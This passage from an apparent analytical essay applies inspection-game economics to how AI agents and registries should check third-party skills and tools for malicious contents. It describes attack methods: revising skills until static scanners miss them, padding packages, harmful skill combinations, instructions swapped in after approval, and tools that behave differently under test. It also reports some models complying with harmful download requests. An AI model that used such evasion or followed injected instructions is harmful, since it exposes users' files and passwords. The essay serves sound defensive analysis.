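If inspection is good enough to make attacks unprofitable, neither player can settle on one choice. If the agent always inspects, the publisher stays honest and the agent wastes c every time. If the agent then stops inspecting, the publisher does better by attacking, which gives the agent a reason to start again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

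An attack earns (1 − qd)G − qdK on average, which is zero when

q·d = G / (G + K)

An inspection saves the agent p·d·L on average and costs c, so the agent has no preference when

p = c / (d·L)

The same equations describe a whole registry if p is the share of tools that are malicious and q is the share of uses that agents check first. Most hobbyists would never steal, whatever the odds, but the result holds as long as enough publishers would. Attackers keep arriving until p reaches c/(d·L), where inspection becomes just worthwhile. This value is also the lower end of the range in which inspecting a single tool is worthwhile, if the terms for false alarms are left out.

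With c at 5 cents, L at $1,000 and SkillGate's detection rate of 76.9%, the equilibrium p is 0.0065%, or about one tool in 15,000. Liu and colleagues found a rate of 0.16%, about 25 times higher. In this model, a rate that high can last only if an inspection costs agents about $1.23 rather than 5 cents, if agents aren't inspecting when it would save them money, or if inspection can't make attacks unprofitable.

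False alarms account for part of the gap. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) solves the same game for two language models, a solver that may give a persuasive wrong answer and an auditor that may challenge it. The auditor loses some of its payoff when it challenges a good answer. Applied to tools, the paper's solution for p is the same lower end with the false-alarm terms put back. For SkillGate and a $10 benefit, p is 0.02% when L is $1,000 and 0.21% when L is $100. The second figure is close to the audit's, but L is illustrative and the match may be a coincidence.

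### What a banned publisher loses

If G is $50 and K is $10, q·d must reach 0.83 to make attacks unprofitable. SkillGate can't reach that threshold even if agents run it on every tool, because q·d can't exceed its detection rate of 0.769. Each malicious tool would still earn its publisher $3.86 on average. More attackers would join until no others were willing, or until agents stopped using tools from unknown publishers. If L is $1,000, an agent should refuse even the tools that pass SkillGate once p exceeds about 4%.

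If K is $450 instead, q·d only needs to reach 0.10, so inspecting 13% of tools is enough to make attacks unprofitable. Even inspecting every tool makes them unprofitable only if K is above G(1 − d)/d, which is about $15 here.

K is probably small in most registries. A banned attacker loses the account and the work put into it, but little else if they can open another account under a new name. At K = $1, q·d would have to reach 0.98. A low K also lets an attacker keep trying. If each new variant has its own 23% chance of getting past SkillGate, an attacker needs 4.3 attempts on average, and at K = $10 the failures cost about $33 in total, less than the $50 gained from the one that succeeds. Making many variants is realistic, since one actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

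A registry could raise K by holding a refundable deposit. Unlike a listing fee, which every publisher pays, a deposit would cost honest publishers only the use of the money, unless the registry kept it by mistake. If the registry inspected 13% of tools with SkillGate and kept a $450 deposit after every flag, publishers would lose the deposit on about one honest tool in 680, so a person would need to confirm each flag first.

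Reputation also raises K. A company that has published under its own domain for years has much more to lose than a new account does. Newcomers have no such history, so they need more inspection even if they are no more inclined to steal.

### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce attacks

In the two equilibrium formulas, K affects only the inspection rate. Raising it makes attacks less attractive, so agents can inspect less, and they cut back until attacking breaks even again. The share of malicious tools stays where it was. With L at $1,000:

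| Penalty K | Inspection rate | Malicious share | Inspection cost per tool | Loss from missed attacks per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 65% | 0.0065% | 3.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| $450 | 13% | 0.0065% | 0.7 cents | 5.9 cents |
| $950 | 6.5% | 0.0065% | 0.3 cents | 6.2 cents |

The total is 6.5 cents in every row. Successful attacks become more common as the penalty rises, because the number of attempts stays the same and agents catch fewer of them.

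Tsebelis (1990) reached this conclusion about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. A heavier penalty makes the police enforce the law less often and leaves the crime rate unchanged, so a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. For tools, that means making inspection cheaper or more accurate, or rewarding whoever finds an attack. With L at $100, the equilibrium p is 0.065%. If the agent that caught an attacker also received the $450 deposit, it would have $550 at stake in each malicious tool instead of $100, and p would fall to 0.012%.

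An earlier article by Tsebelis, *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), contrasts two decisions. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella faces a chance of rain that doesn't depend on their plans. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to how people drive. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the second decision like the first. The thresholds for inspecting a single tool assume that the chance of an attack doesn't depend on inspection. That is reasonable for one agent among thousands, which can't change what attackers do, but a registry that assumed the same would commit the fallacy, because attackers respond to its inspections.

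### Objections and experiments

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argue that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. If both sides move at once, they argue, it holds only when the players have separate options rather than a continuous range, and only for small enough changes in payoffs. The second condition matters a great deal for tools because raising K from $10 to $20 crosses the $15 line, which lets SkillGate stop attacks if agents run it on 93% of tools. In the model, p then falls from 4% or more to 0.0065%. A heavier penalty could therefore help a lot where a ban costs a publisher almost nothing, as it probably does in most registries. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs in Tsebelis's game from empirical studies of crime and also found that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

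People in laboratories don't behave quite as the equilibrium predicts either. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played the game for 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The others could spend 5 points to check one player and received 10 if they found a theft. The penalty for a detected thief was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

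Inspection fell less than predicted, and theft fell too. This happened whichever of the two penalties came first. Rauhut and Junker argue that people are not rational enough for the paradox to appear, since inspectors who don't cut back fully leave thieves facing a real increase in risk. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in such games. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, likewise found that fines deterred rule-breaking in an inspection experiment. Software that runs the same scan on every tool responds to penalties even less than these inspectors did, so harsher penalties should reduce attacks on its users as long as scanning is not cut back.

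Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced the two calculating players with simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually leaves either no criminals or only criminals. A high penalty makes the crime-free outcome more likely, but a penalty barely larger than the gain from crime also works well, so intermediate penalties work worst. When inspectors are extremely rare, the penalty has no effect, and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start.

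The extinction result probably doesn't carry over to registries. Crime can disappear for good in the simulation because no criminals are left to copy, but a registry that anyone can join will keep getting new attackers. The cycles are more plausible, because after a quiet year agents would have little reason to keep inspecting, which would give attackers a reason to come back.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that their solver and auditor had no stable equilibrium, so the researchers kept adjusting both models' rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%. A registry could similarly raise deposits or bounties when attacks increase, but it has much less control than someone who trains both models.

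### Announcing the inspection rate

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's first objection leads to a better policy. A registry can announce its inspection rate q and stick to it, so that publishers know q before deciding whether to attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. If q·d is just above G/(G + K), attacking loses money, so nobody does it and the registry pays only q·c per tool.

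With commitment, perfect detection and K at $450, the expected inspection cost is 10% of 5 cents, or half a cent per tool. Without commitment, it is the full 5 cents, since an agent that is indifferent about inspecting does no better than one that always pays c. At SkillGate's detection rate, the expected cost is 0.65 cents with commitment and 6.5 cents without. Commitment also gives the penalty its ordinary effect, because doubling G + K halves the number of inspections needed. But if K is $10 and SkillGate is a registry's only check, no announced inspection rate is high enough to deter malicious publishers.

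The inspection rate should depend on how much an attacker could earn from the tool. At K = $450 with SkillGate, a tool that could earn an attacker $5 needs inspection 1.4% of the time, and one that could earn $500 needs it 68% of the time. A registry that inspected both at the same rate would inspect harmless-looking converters too often and tools that handle passwords too rarely.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a principal who pays benefits based on what applicants report about themselves, such as a welfare agency with a limit on assets. The principal commits to a published audit rate for each kind of report, and the applicants then respond in whichever stable way is worst for the principal. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits never hurt the principal in this setting, which is the opposite of Tsebelis's result for penalties.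 They also show that a best audit policy may not exist, although some policy always comes as close to the best value as desired. The same problem arises in the tool example, because an attacker might still attack at exactly the break-even rate. The registry must therefore choose a slightly higher rate, and there is no lowest rate above break-even.

Das and colleagues find that, under some assumptions about how publishers behave, a registry that adjusts its inspections in response to what they submit does no better than one that fixes its inspection rates in advance.

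The registry will find it hard to keep its promise to inspect. Once the announcement has worked, p is zero, every inspection comes back clean, and skipping the next one seems to save money at no risk. If publishers expect the registry to skip inspections for this reason, the announcement has no effect. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) analyzes a principal who repeatedly inspects the same party but can't commit to a policy. The principal's best option is to inspect on a predictable schedule, though it would do better if it could commit to random inspections. Taking a long-term view doesn't fully replace commitment, since *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2008) shows that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

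Developers can commit to random inspections more credibly than a police force can. They can build the random draw into the program that runs the agent, where the model can't skip it, and publish the code. A registry could publish a log of its inspections so that outsiders could check how often it inspects tools.

### Why the checks should be random

Economists have studied random audits in a problem called costly state verification. In Robert Townsend's 1979 version, a lender must pay for an audit to learn how well a borrower's business did. If the audits follow a fixed rule, the lender must audit everyone who reports doing too badly to repay, because dishonest borrowers would choose any bad report that never led to an audit. Ten years later, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that auditing at random generally does better. If a lie saves the borrower $80 and getting caught costs the borrower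 $320, a liar breaks even on average when the lender audits one bad report in five. Auditing slightly more often keeps borrowers honest at about a fifth of the expense of auditing every bad report.

A fixed rule for choosing which tools to inspect wastes inspections in a similar way. A registry might inspect 13% of its tools by checking all those in certain categories. Attackers would publish in the other categories, so the inspections would deter nobody. Choosing the same number of tools at random after publication gives every malicious tool a 13% chance of inspection, which is enough to deter attackers when K is $450.

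An organization can also choose its scanners at random. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues, 2020) models an organization that can run only a few of 86 antivirus tools, none of which detects more than 84% of the vulnerabilities in a large set of malicious files. If the organization always runs the same few, attackers can find the gaps by watching what gets through. The paper calculates the best probabilities for choosing among small sets of tools, assuming an attacker who knows the probabilities but not which set will be drawn. Choosing this way outperformed both fixed sets selected for their past record and sets drawn with equal probability. The attackers were modeled rather than real, and the payoffs came from public ratings of how serious and how exploitable each vulnerability is.

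Choosing between scanners at random can catch more attacks than always using the same one. Suppose one scanner catches 90% of attacks in scripts and 10% of attacks in instructions, and another does the reverse. An agent that always uses the same scanner catches only 10% of attacks, because attackers pick the kind it usually misses. An agent that tosses a coin to choose catches 50% of either kind while still running only one scanner per tool.

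### When punishment has a price

Under the formulas so far, a registry would set K as high as it could and inspect almost nothing. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) gives a reason not to. Its example is a hospital that audits employees who look at patients' records. The hospital can audit only one of several targets, drawn at random, and it chooses a punishment level x between 0 and 1. Punishment lowers the hospital's payoff by ax whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because people work less well in fear of heavy fines. The employee sees the whole policy and then picks the most attractive target. Committing to the policy first gives the hospital a better payoff than any equilibrium without commitment.

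A registry with heavy deposits would lose honest publishers in much the same way. Let each dollar of K cost it one cent per tool, and let a thorough review cost $10 and catch everything. With G at $50:

| Penalty K | Reviews per tool | Penalty cost per tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
| $174 | $2.24 | $1.74 | $3.97 |
| $450 | $1.00 | $4.50 | $5.50 |

The best penalty is intermediate and satisfies (G + K)² = G·c/(a·d). It rises as inspecting becomes more burdensome and falls as punishing becomes more burdensome.

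Finding the best policy is harder with many targets. For any fixed punishment, a computer can quickly find the best audit probabilities with a linear program. But the result can rise and fall several times as the punishment increases, so a search that only moves toward better values may miss the best one. Blocki and colleagues found a method that gets as close to the best policy as desired in a reasonable time. Their follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows several auditors, each able to check only certain targets. This is closer to a registry in which one scanner reads scripts and another reads instructions. The paper also considers a separate punishment for each target, which would let a registry ask for larger deposits from publishers whose tools handle passwords.

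### When many agents share the same attackers

An attacker usually publishes a tool for everyone, so deterrence depends on the average inspection rate among all the agents that might use it. If one agent in 10,000 starts to inspect 13% of its tools, the average rises by 0.0013 percentage points, which no attacker will notice. That agent bears the whole burden of inspecting, but almost all of the slight deterrent benefit goes to others, so agents acting alone will inspect only for their own protection.

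A developer with many users has more effect on the average inspection rate. If one company's software runs 30% of the agents, inspecting 43% of their tools brings the average to 13% even if nobody else inspects anything. This also protects competitors that don't inspect tools themselves, which may discourage the company from inspecting.

Free riding gets worse when agents can share reports. Suppose N agents are about to use the same tool, and a registry removes it for everyone as soon as one inspection finds it malicious. Inspection is perfect and costs c, which is less than each agent's expected loss, pL. Each agent wants the tool inspected but would prefer that another agent do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma.

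If each agent inspects with probability q, the chance that none of the other N − 1 does is (1 − q)^(N−1). An agent has no preference between inspecting and waiting when

(1 − q)^(N−1) · pL = c

The chance that nobody at all inspects is then

(1 − q)^N = (c / pL)^(N/(N−1))

At p = 0.16% and L = $100, each agent's expected loss is 16 cents. With c at 5 cents:

| Agents | Chance that each one inspects | Chance that nobody inspects |
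|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 10% |
| 10 | 12% | 27% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 31% |

Adding potential inspectors makes it less likely that anyone inspects. With 1,000 agents, the group's expected cost is $50, although a single 5-cent inspection would have protected them all. If L were $20, each agent's expected loss would be 3.2 cents, less than the cost of an inspection, so none would inspect and the group's expected loss would be $32.

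Here the penalty does affect p. An agent that expects others to inspect has less reason to do so itself. A heavier penalty means that attackers stay away at a lower chance of detection, so each agent is more likely to be the only one looking, and will inspect at a lower p. With many agents, the equilibrium is close to

p = (c/L) × (G + K)/K

For L = $100 and G = $50, p is 0.3% when K is $10 and 0.056% when K is $450. Tsebelis's result is about one inspector facing one offender, and it doesn't hold when inspectors can rely on one another.

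The dilemma depends on agents not knowing what others have done. If the registry showed which tools had already been inspected, it would be worth 5 cents for the first agent to check a tool, and the rest could use its result. They would also need a reason to trust that result, because an attacker could pose as an inspector and report that a malicious tool is safe.

### Whether a few careful readers are enough

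Economists have a more hopeful account of markets where most buyers don't read the terms. If enough buyers compare terms, and sellers can't tell which buyers do, sellers have to offer good terms to everyone or lose the careful ones. This informed-minority argument has influenced courts and scholars. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested it on software licenses by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license, and most of those read at most a small part.

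A 2009 draft of the study compares this with an example by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who made the informed-minority argument in 1979. In their example, about a third of buyers had to be informed for the market to work well. The draft also estimates what it would cost a seller to add a term that favors buyers, such as maintenance and support, and concludes that losing every customer who reads the license would be cheaper. That would probably be true even with a hundred times as many readers. The few who did read chose sensibly, opening the licenses of small companies and free software more often, but there were too few of them to push sellers toward better terms.

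Such a minority would deter attackers just as little if each reader protected only itself. If 0.2% of agents inspected with SkillGate's detection rate, K would have to be about $32,500 to make a $50 attack unprofitable.

Shared reports change the calculation. A seller with a bad license loses only the customers who read it, but an attacker can lose everyone after a single report. Let g be the gain from each victim. The attacker's break-even condition becomes

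q·d = g / (g + K)

If the $50 comes from 500 victims, g is 10 cents. A minority of 0.2% is then enough when K is above $65, rather than above $32,500. With K at $10, agents would need to inspect 1.3% of the time, whereas without shared reports no inspection rate was high enough.

But such a small minority can only deter attacks. Among 500 users of a malicious tool, the chance that at least one of the 0.2% detects it is about 54%, and by then a few hundred others may have used it. The calculation also assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to catch the attack. If everyone uses the same scanner, a tool that gets past it once will always get past it, and at K = $10 attacks stay profitable whatever the inspection rate. Finally, the argument assumes that publishers can't tell inspectors from ordinary users, but a tool can get around this by behaving differently during a test.

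Agents that inspect tools could be a much larger minority than shoppers who read licenses. Bakos and colleagues conclude that reading and understanding the license, rather than finding it, was the obstacle for shoppers. An agent can read a typical skill for a few cents, and the agent's developer can make occasional inspection the default.

### Inspection by the registry

A registry can avoid the volunteer's dilemma by inspecting each tool once on behalf of everyone. GPT-6.2 Astra could read all 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June for about $3,500, if each cost as much to read as the median package. Repeating the reading at each of the 62 million downloads would cost agents more than $3 million. Unlike a single agent, a registry can also announce a policy, hold deposits and remove tools for all users.

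A registry may have little incentive to inspect, however, because its users bear the losses. If a missed attack costs the registry only $10 in lost reputation, a 5-cent scan with SkillGate is worthwhile to the registry only when p is above 0.65%, even if the same attack would cost a user $1,000. Tsebelis's advice about the police applies most directly to this situation. A registry that had to compensate victims would want to inspect much more.

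Central inspection also makes every user depend on the same check. At a base rate of 0.16%, a pass from SkillGate lowers p to 0.037%. An agent with $100 at stake then has an expected loss of about 4 cents per use, so it should use the tool without paying 5 cents for even a perfect inspection of its own. If the registry's detection rate later fell to 15% without anyone noticing, the true p after a pass would be 0.14% and the expected loss would be 14 cents. Agents would still be skipping inspections that had become worth paying for. Attackers might be the first to notice the drop, and p would then start to rise, because with G and K both at $50 it takes a detection rate of 50% to deter them.

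Some independent checking by agents would limit the damage if the registry's scanner failed completely. Agents that inspected a random 1.3% of the tools they used could still make the attack on 500 victims unprofitable at K = $10, if they shared their findings and their scanners had different blind spots. At 5 cents per inspection, this would cost each agent less than a tenth of a cent per tool used.

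## What changes when attackers hide or alter the contents

An attacker who expects inspection can keep publishing tools and try to make inspection less effective. Making harmful contents look ordinary lowers the detection rate d, and adding extra material raises the inspection cost c. Some harm appears only when an agent combines several tools, so inspecting them one at a time can't find it. Contents can also change after an agent has approved them, making the earlier result out of date.

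### Harm that looks ordinary

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) compared several scanners on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills. Most of the scanners are static, meaning they judge a skill's files without running them. The last column below applies each scanner's error rates to the $10 converter, with p at 0.16% and L at $5,000. It gives each check's value before subtracting its cost, assuming the agent ignores any verdict too weak to change its choice.

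| Check | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Value per converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | $0 |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | $3.71 |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | $4.39 |
| SkillScanner with a language model as judge | 98% | 90% | $0 |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% | $6.22 |

Lan and Xiao then revised 20 of the malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the version that looked least suspicious to the static scanners. SkillScanner caught all 20 originals but none of the revised skills after one round, and Aguara caught none after two rounds.

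An agent that didn't know about this drop would greatly underestimate the risk from tools that passed. If SkillScanner still caught 70% of malicious converters, one that passed would have a 0.05% chance of being malicious and an expected loss of $2.72. If it catches none, the chance is 0.18% and the expected loss is $9.07. That is slightly worse than for an unscanned converter, because the scanner still rejects some harmless ones. Low detection also weakens deterrence, which depends on the inspection rate multiplied by the detection rate.

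Runtime Skill Audit still caught 19 or 20 of the revised skills in every round. It runs each skill in a sandbox and judges what happens. Before the run, a language model works out what the skill might touch, such as files, saved memory or the network. The system then writes plausible tasks that would use those parts and sets up the files and fake passwords the tasks need. A skill counts as malicious if the record of the run shows a harmful step, even if the agent refused to carry it out. Targeting the tasks improves accuracy. Without its stored knowledge of common attacks, the system caught 82% of malicious skills and its false alarm rate doubled to 16%.

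The result for revised skills is weaker than it looks because the revisions were selected to evade the static scanners, not the audit. An attacker who adapted to the audit might evade it more often. Like any trial run, the audit can also miss a trigger that none of its tasks sets off, as Lan and Xiao acknowledge. Four false alarms among 50 benign skills is also a high rate when little money is at stake. If L were $100, a flag would raise p only to 1.7%, and the agent should still use the converter.

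Attacks that make false claims can be even harder to detect from text alone. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two classifiers on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that an email assistant already had authority to act. One classifier gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless email 43% of the time, and the other did so 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A check that does no better than guessing flags malicious and benign tools equally often, so its result leaves p unchanged.

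### More to read

An attacker can lengthen a package with almost no effort, which makes it more expensive to inspect. With L at $100 and p at 0.16%, inspecting the converter is no longer worthwhile once it costs more than 16 cents. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict, GPT-6.2 Astra reaches that limit after reading 15,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Luna after about 1.6 million. Padding is therefore most effective against agents that rely on expensive models to read packages.

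An agent can respond by rejecting very long packages without reading them. Most skills are far shorter than 15,000 tokens, so a limit at that length would probably exclude few honest publishers of simple tools like converters. If a tool really needs long documentation, the agent would have to read it all or restrict what the tool can access.

Length is a bigger problem in tools' replies, because every call can return new text. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers exhaustive inspection of these replies infeasible. Its system, ClawGuard, instead checks the actions that the agent proposes. Before the first call, it derives rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them. A hidden instruction in a reply can then cause an action only if the rules allow it or the user approves it. The amount of checking therefore depends on the number of actions rather than the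 amount of text, but this approach assumes that the rules are narrow enough to exclude harmful actions.

### Tools that are harmful only together

An agent can leak private files if one skill reads them and another sends web requests, even though neither skill could leak them alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such combinations are, using a list of eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations of them. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills did.

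Most of those flags were false alarms. Wang and colleagues had a person review 200 of them with help from two language models, and estimated that 18.2% of all the flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). Under a further assumption about how the risks overlap, about 4% of pairs are risky. An agent with 20 skills has 190 pairs, so about eight would be risky if the skills were a random selection from the 651.

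Whether a risky pair causes harm depends heavily on the model. Given certain pairs and a direct request to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began the download in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. But models were most likely to comply when they had no skills installed, so the skills did not cause them to comply. The 4% measures what the pairs make possible and would be a poor estimate of how often agents with those skills do damage.

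*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives stronger evidence that combining skills can itself create a risk. It tested cases in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on average when the agent had only one of the two skills. With both, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against DeepSeek-V4, and less often against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

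Tools that create risks in combination can also come from one publisher. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and repeatedly found risks in chains of tools on the same server, including cases where one tool could be used to bypass another's safety check.

Reading every combination quickly becomes too expensive. Astra can read 20 median packages one at a time for about $1.08, but reading all 190 pairs costs about $13, and there are 1,140 groups of three. The rules that Wang and colleagues use take less than a millisecond per skill installation, but about four in five of their flags are false. Proving that safe components remain safe together is an open problem, according to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026). It is often cheaper to keep the capabilities apart, for example by blocking network access while a skill handles private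 files.

### Contents that change after approval

In June 2026 the security firm AIR described a test of how far a changeable skill could spread. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR published a web-page-building skill that relied on instructions from an outside page AIR controlled. Every scanner the firm tried marked the skill safe, and a popular marketplace accepted it. After people installed it, AIR changed the outside page. The new instructions only made the agent send the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached.

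AIR put the number at about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and the firm was launching its own skill marketplace. The weakness doesn't depend on the figure, because the scanners had checked the package they received, and the part that later changed was outside it.

Criminals used a similar delay that summer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the dates for the cloned skills that reached 1.7 million installs, a total that includes repeat installs. The skills were harmless when the skills.sh registry first showed installs for them on July 5. The attacker added malicious instructions on July 11, and the skills stayed available until August 2. An agent that inspected them before July 11 could have correctly judged them harmless and still have been in danger a few days later.

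The platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, so nearly all of the 22-day delay was the time it took to notice the change. Detection was much faster on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, where the same attacker published two malicious packages. Outside researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

### Fixing a version and saving the verdict

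The simplest protection against later changes is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code. An agent can record a tool's hash when it approves the tool, then refuse to load any version whose hash doesn't match. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* estimates that checking a hash and a digital signature takes less than two milliseconds per call.

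A hash shows only that the contents are the same as before, so if the inspection missed an attack, the agent will keep loading it. Keeping the inspected version also blocks repairs to legitimate tools until someone inspects the new version. Most importantly, the hash has to cover everything that affects the tool's behavior. AIR's skill would have passed a hash check after the change because its own files had not changed. A remote server can change without any new files reaching the agent, and Chen and colleagues saw replies drift even when the version number stayed the same.

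ClawGuard builds on the same idea by saving verdicts. A language model reads a skill before its first use, and the system reuses the verdict for as long as the contents stay the same. If they change, the model reads the skill again. On a test of attacks hidden in skills, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks that failed from 57% to 87%. Its other protections were also active, so this result doesn't show how good the saved verdicts were.

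Saved verdicts can be out of date even when the system records hashes. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) checked 18,543 of his own scanner's verdicts on descriptions in the official MCP registry. For 747 of them (4%), the registry no longer published the text that the scanner had judged. In about half of these, the publisher had since changed the description. In the rest, the scanner had read an old copy of the registry, so the verdict was already out of date when issued. Expiry dates would have helped little, since only 13 of the 747 verdicts had expired. The scanner had begun storing hashes only that July, shortly before the check, and nothing had yet compared them with the current text.

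Bharti recommends re-checking a description as soon as its hash changes and checking the whole registry regularly. Focusing on entries that have changed before works poorly. Re-checking the 5% of entries whose descriptions had changed most often would have caught only about 20% of the existing entries whose descriptions changed next, and would have missed all new entries.

### How often to inspect again

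Without a hash that covers everything, an agent can only inspect the tool again from time to time. Suppose harmful changes arrive at random at rate h per day, and each costs ℓ per day until an inspection finds it. If the agent inspects every τ days, the expected number of days that a harmful change goes unnoticed in each interval is

∫₀^τ (τ − t) h e^(−ht) dt ≈ hτ²/2

The approximation holds when hτ is small, so that a change in any one interval is unlikely. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) uses an integral of this form for machines that fail unnoticed between inspections. Multiplying by ℓ, adding the inspection cost and dividing by τ gives the average daily cost:

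c/τ + hℓτ/2

The first term falls as inspections become rarer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

τ = √(2c / (hℓ))

If c is 5 cents, h is 0.001 and ℓ is $100, the best interval is one day. The agent then pays 5 cents a day for inspections and loses an average of 5 cents a day to changes it hasn't yet found. If the tool is worth less than 10 cents a day, the agent should stop using it.

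| Harmful changes per day (h) | Loss per day (ℓ) | Best interval | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours | $1.00 |
| 0.001 | $100 | 1 day | 10 cents |
| 0.0001 | $100 | 3.2 days | 3.2 cents |
| 0.00001 | $100 | 10 days | 1 cent |

Nobody has measured h, but it is probably well below 0.001 for most tools. Bharti found that 3.3% of descriptions in the MCP registry changed within 30 days, or about 0.001 per day, and few of those changes can have been malicious. If one in 100 were, h would be about 0.00001. This estimate is rough because a server can change its behavior without changing its description. But because the inspection interval depends on the square root of h, an agent that overestimates h by a factor of 100 will inspect only ten times too often.

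New tools need more frequent checks. Bharti found that registry entries changed 3 to 5.5 times as often in their first week as in their tenth. If harmful changes follow the same pattern, the interval between checks should be about half as long for a new tool as for one in its tenth week.

The formula assumes that inspection detects every harmful change. If each inspection instead had an independent 76.9% chance of detecting a harmful change, the best interval between inspections in the main example would shorten from 24 hours to 19. But repeating the same scan on the same contents will often give the same wrong result, and then the agent will miss the change however often it inspects.

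It also assumes that damage builds up over time. But a password can be stolen the first time the agent uses a tool after it changes, so the agent has to inspect the tool before that use. With h at 0.001 and a one-time loss of $100, the expected loss is 10 cents a day. If the agent uses the tool once a day, a 5-cent check before each use is worthwhile. If it uses the tool ten times a day, each check prevents only 1 cent of expected loss, and the agent would do better to limit what the tool can reach.

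### Why the timing should be random

The calculation of the best interval assumes that the attacker ignores when inspections happen. An attacker who knows that checks run daily at noon can make a change just after noon and have a full day before the next check, twice the average for a change made at a random time. An attacker who needs less than a day can finish before the next check and never be caught.

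An agent can prevent this by making the wait between checks unpredictable. If it runs a check in any given minute with probability 1 in 1,440, it still averages one check a day, but the time since the last check reveals nothing about when the next will come. The chance that a check occurs during a harmful period of s days is then 1 − e^(−s):

| How long the harmful version is present | Daily check at a known time | Random checks, one a day on average |
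|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 0% | 22% |
| 23 hours | 0% | 62% |
| 3 days | 100% | 95% |

The percentages in the first column apply if the attacker starts just after a check. Checking at random times makes catching long attacks slightly less certain but gives some chance of catching short ones.

Random checking also costs more when changes are unrelated to the schedule. If checks average one a day, the average wait until the next check is a full day, rather than half a day with fixed checks. The best average interval therefore falls to √(c/(hℓ)), or 17 hours in the main example, and the total cost rises from 10 cents a day to 14.

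Security researchers study this problem through a game called FlipIt, in which two players secretly compete for control of a resource. *QFlip* (2019) describes versions with fixed and random timing. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a common compromise, choosing the first check at random and then keeping a fixed interval. This works only until the attacker observes one check, because the attacker can then predict the rest.

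Random timing isn't always necessary, though. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyzes a defender whose moves the attacker can see. When both sides have limited resources, a fixed schedule is a best response to an attacker who moves at random intervals and doesn't adapt. Attackers in such games usually gain in proportion to how long they hold control, so unlike someone stealing a password, they have little reason to leave early. Even random checks fail against a remote server that can distinguish an inspection from ordinary use.

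### When no policy can separate safe from unsafe

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit that applies however carefully an agent reasons. Suppose an action is appropriate in a safe situation, but in an unsafe one an attacker has made it look appropriate. If the agent has the same verified and unverified observations in both situations, any policy must take the action with the same probability u in each. The agent then wrongly acts with probability u in the unsafe situation and wrongly declines with probability 1 − u in the safe one. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

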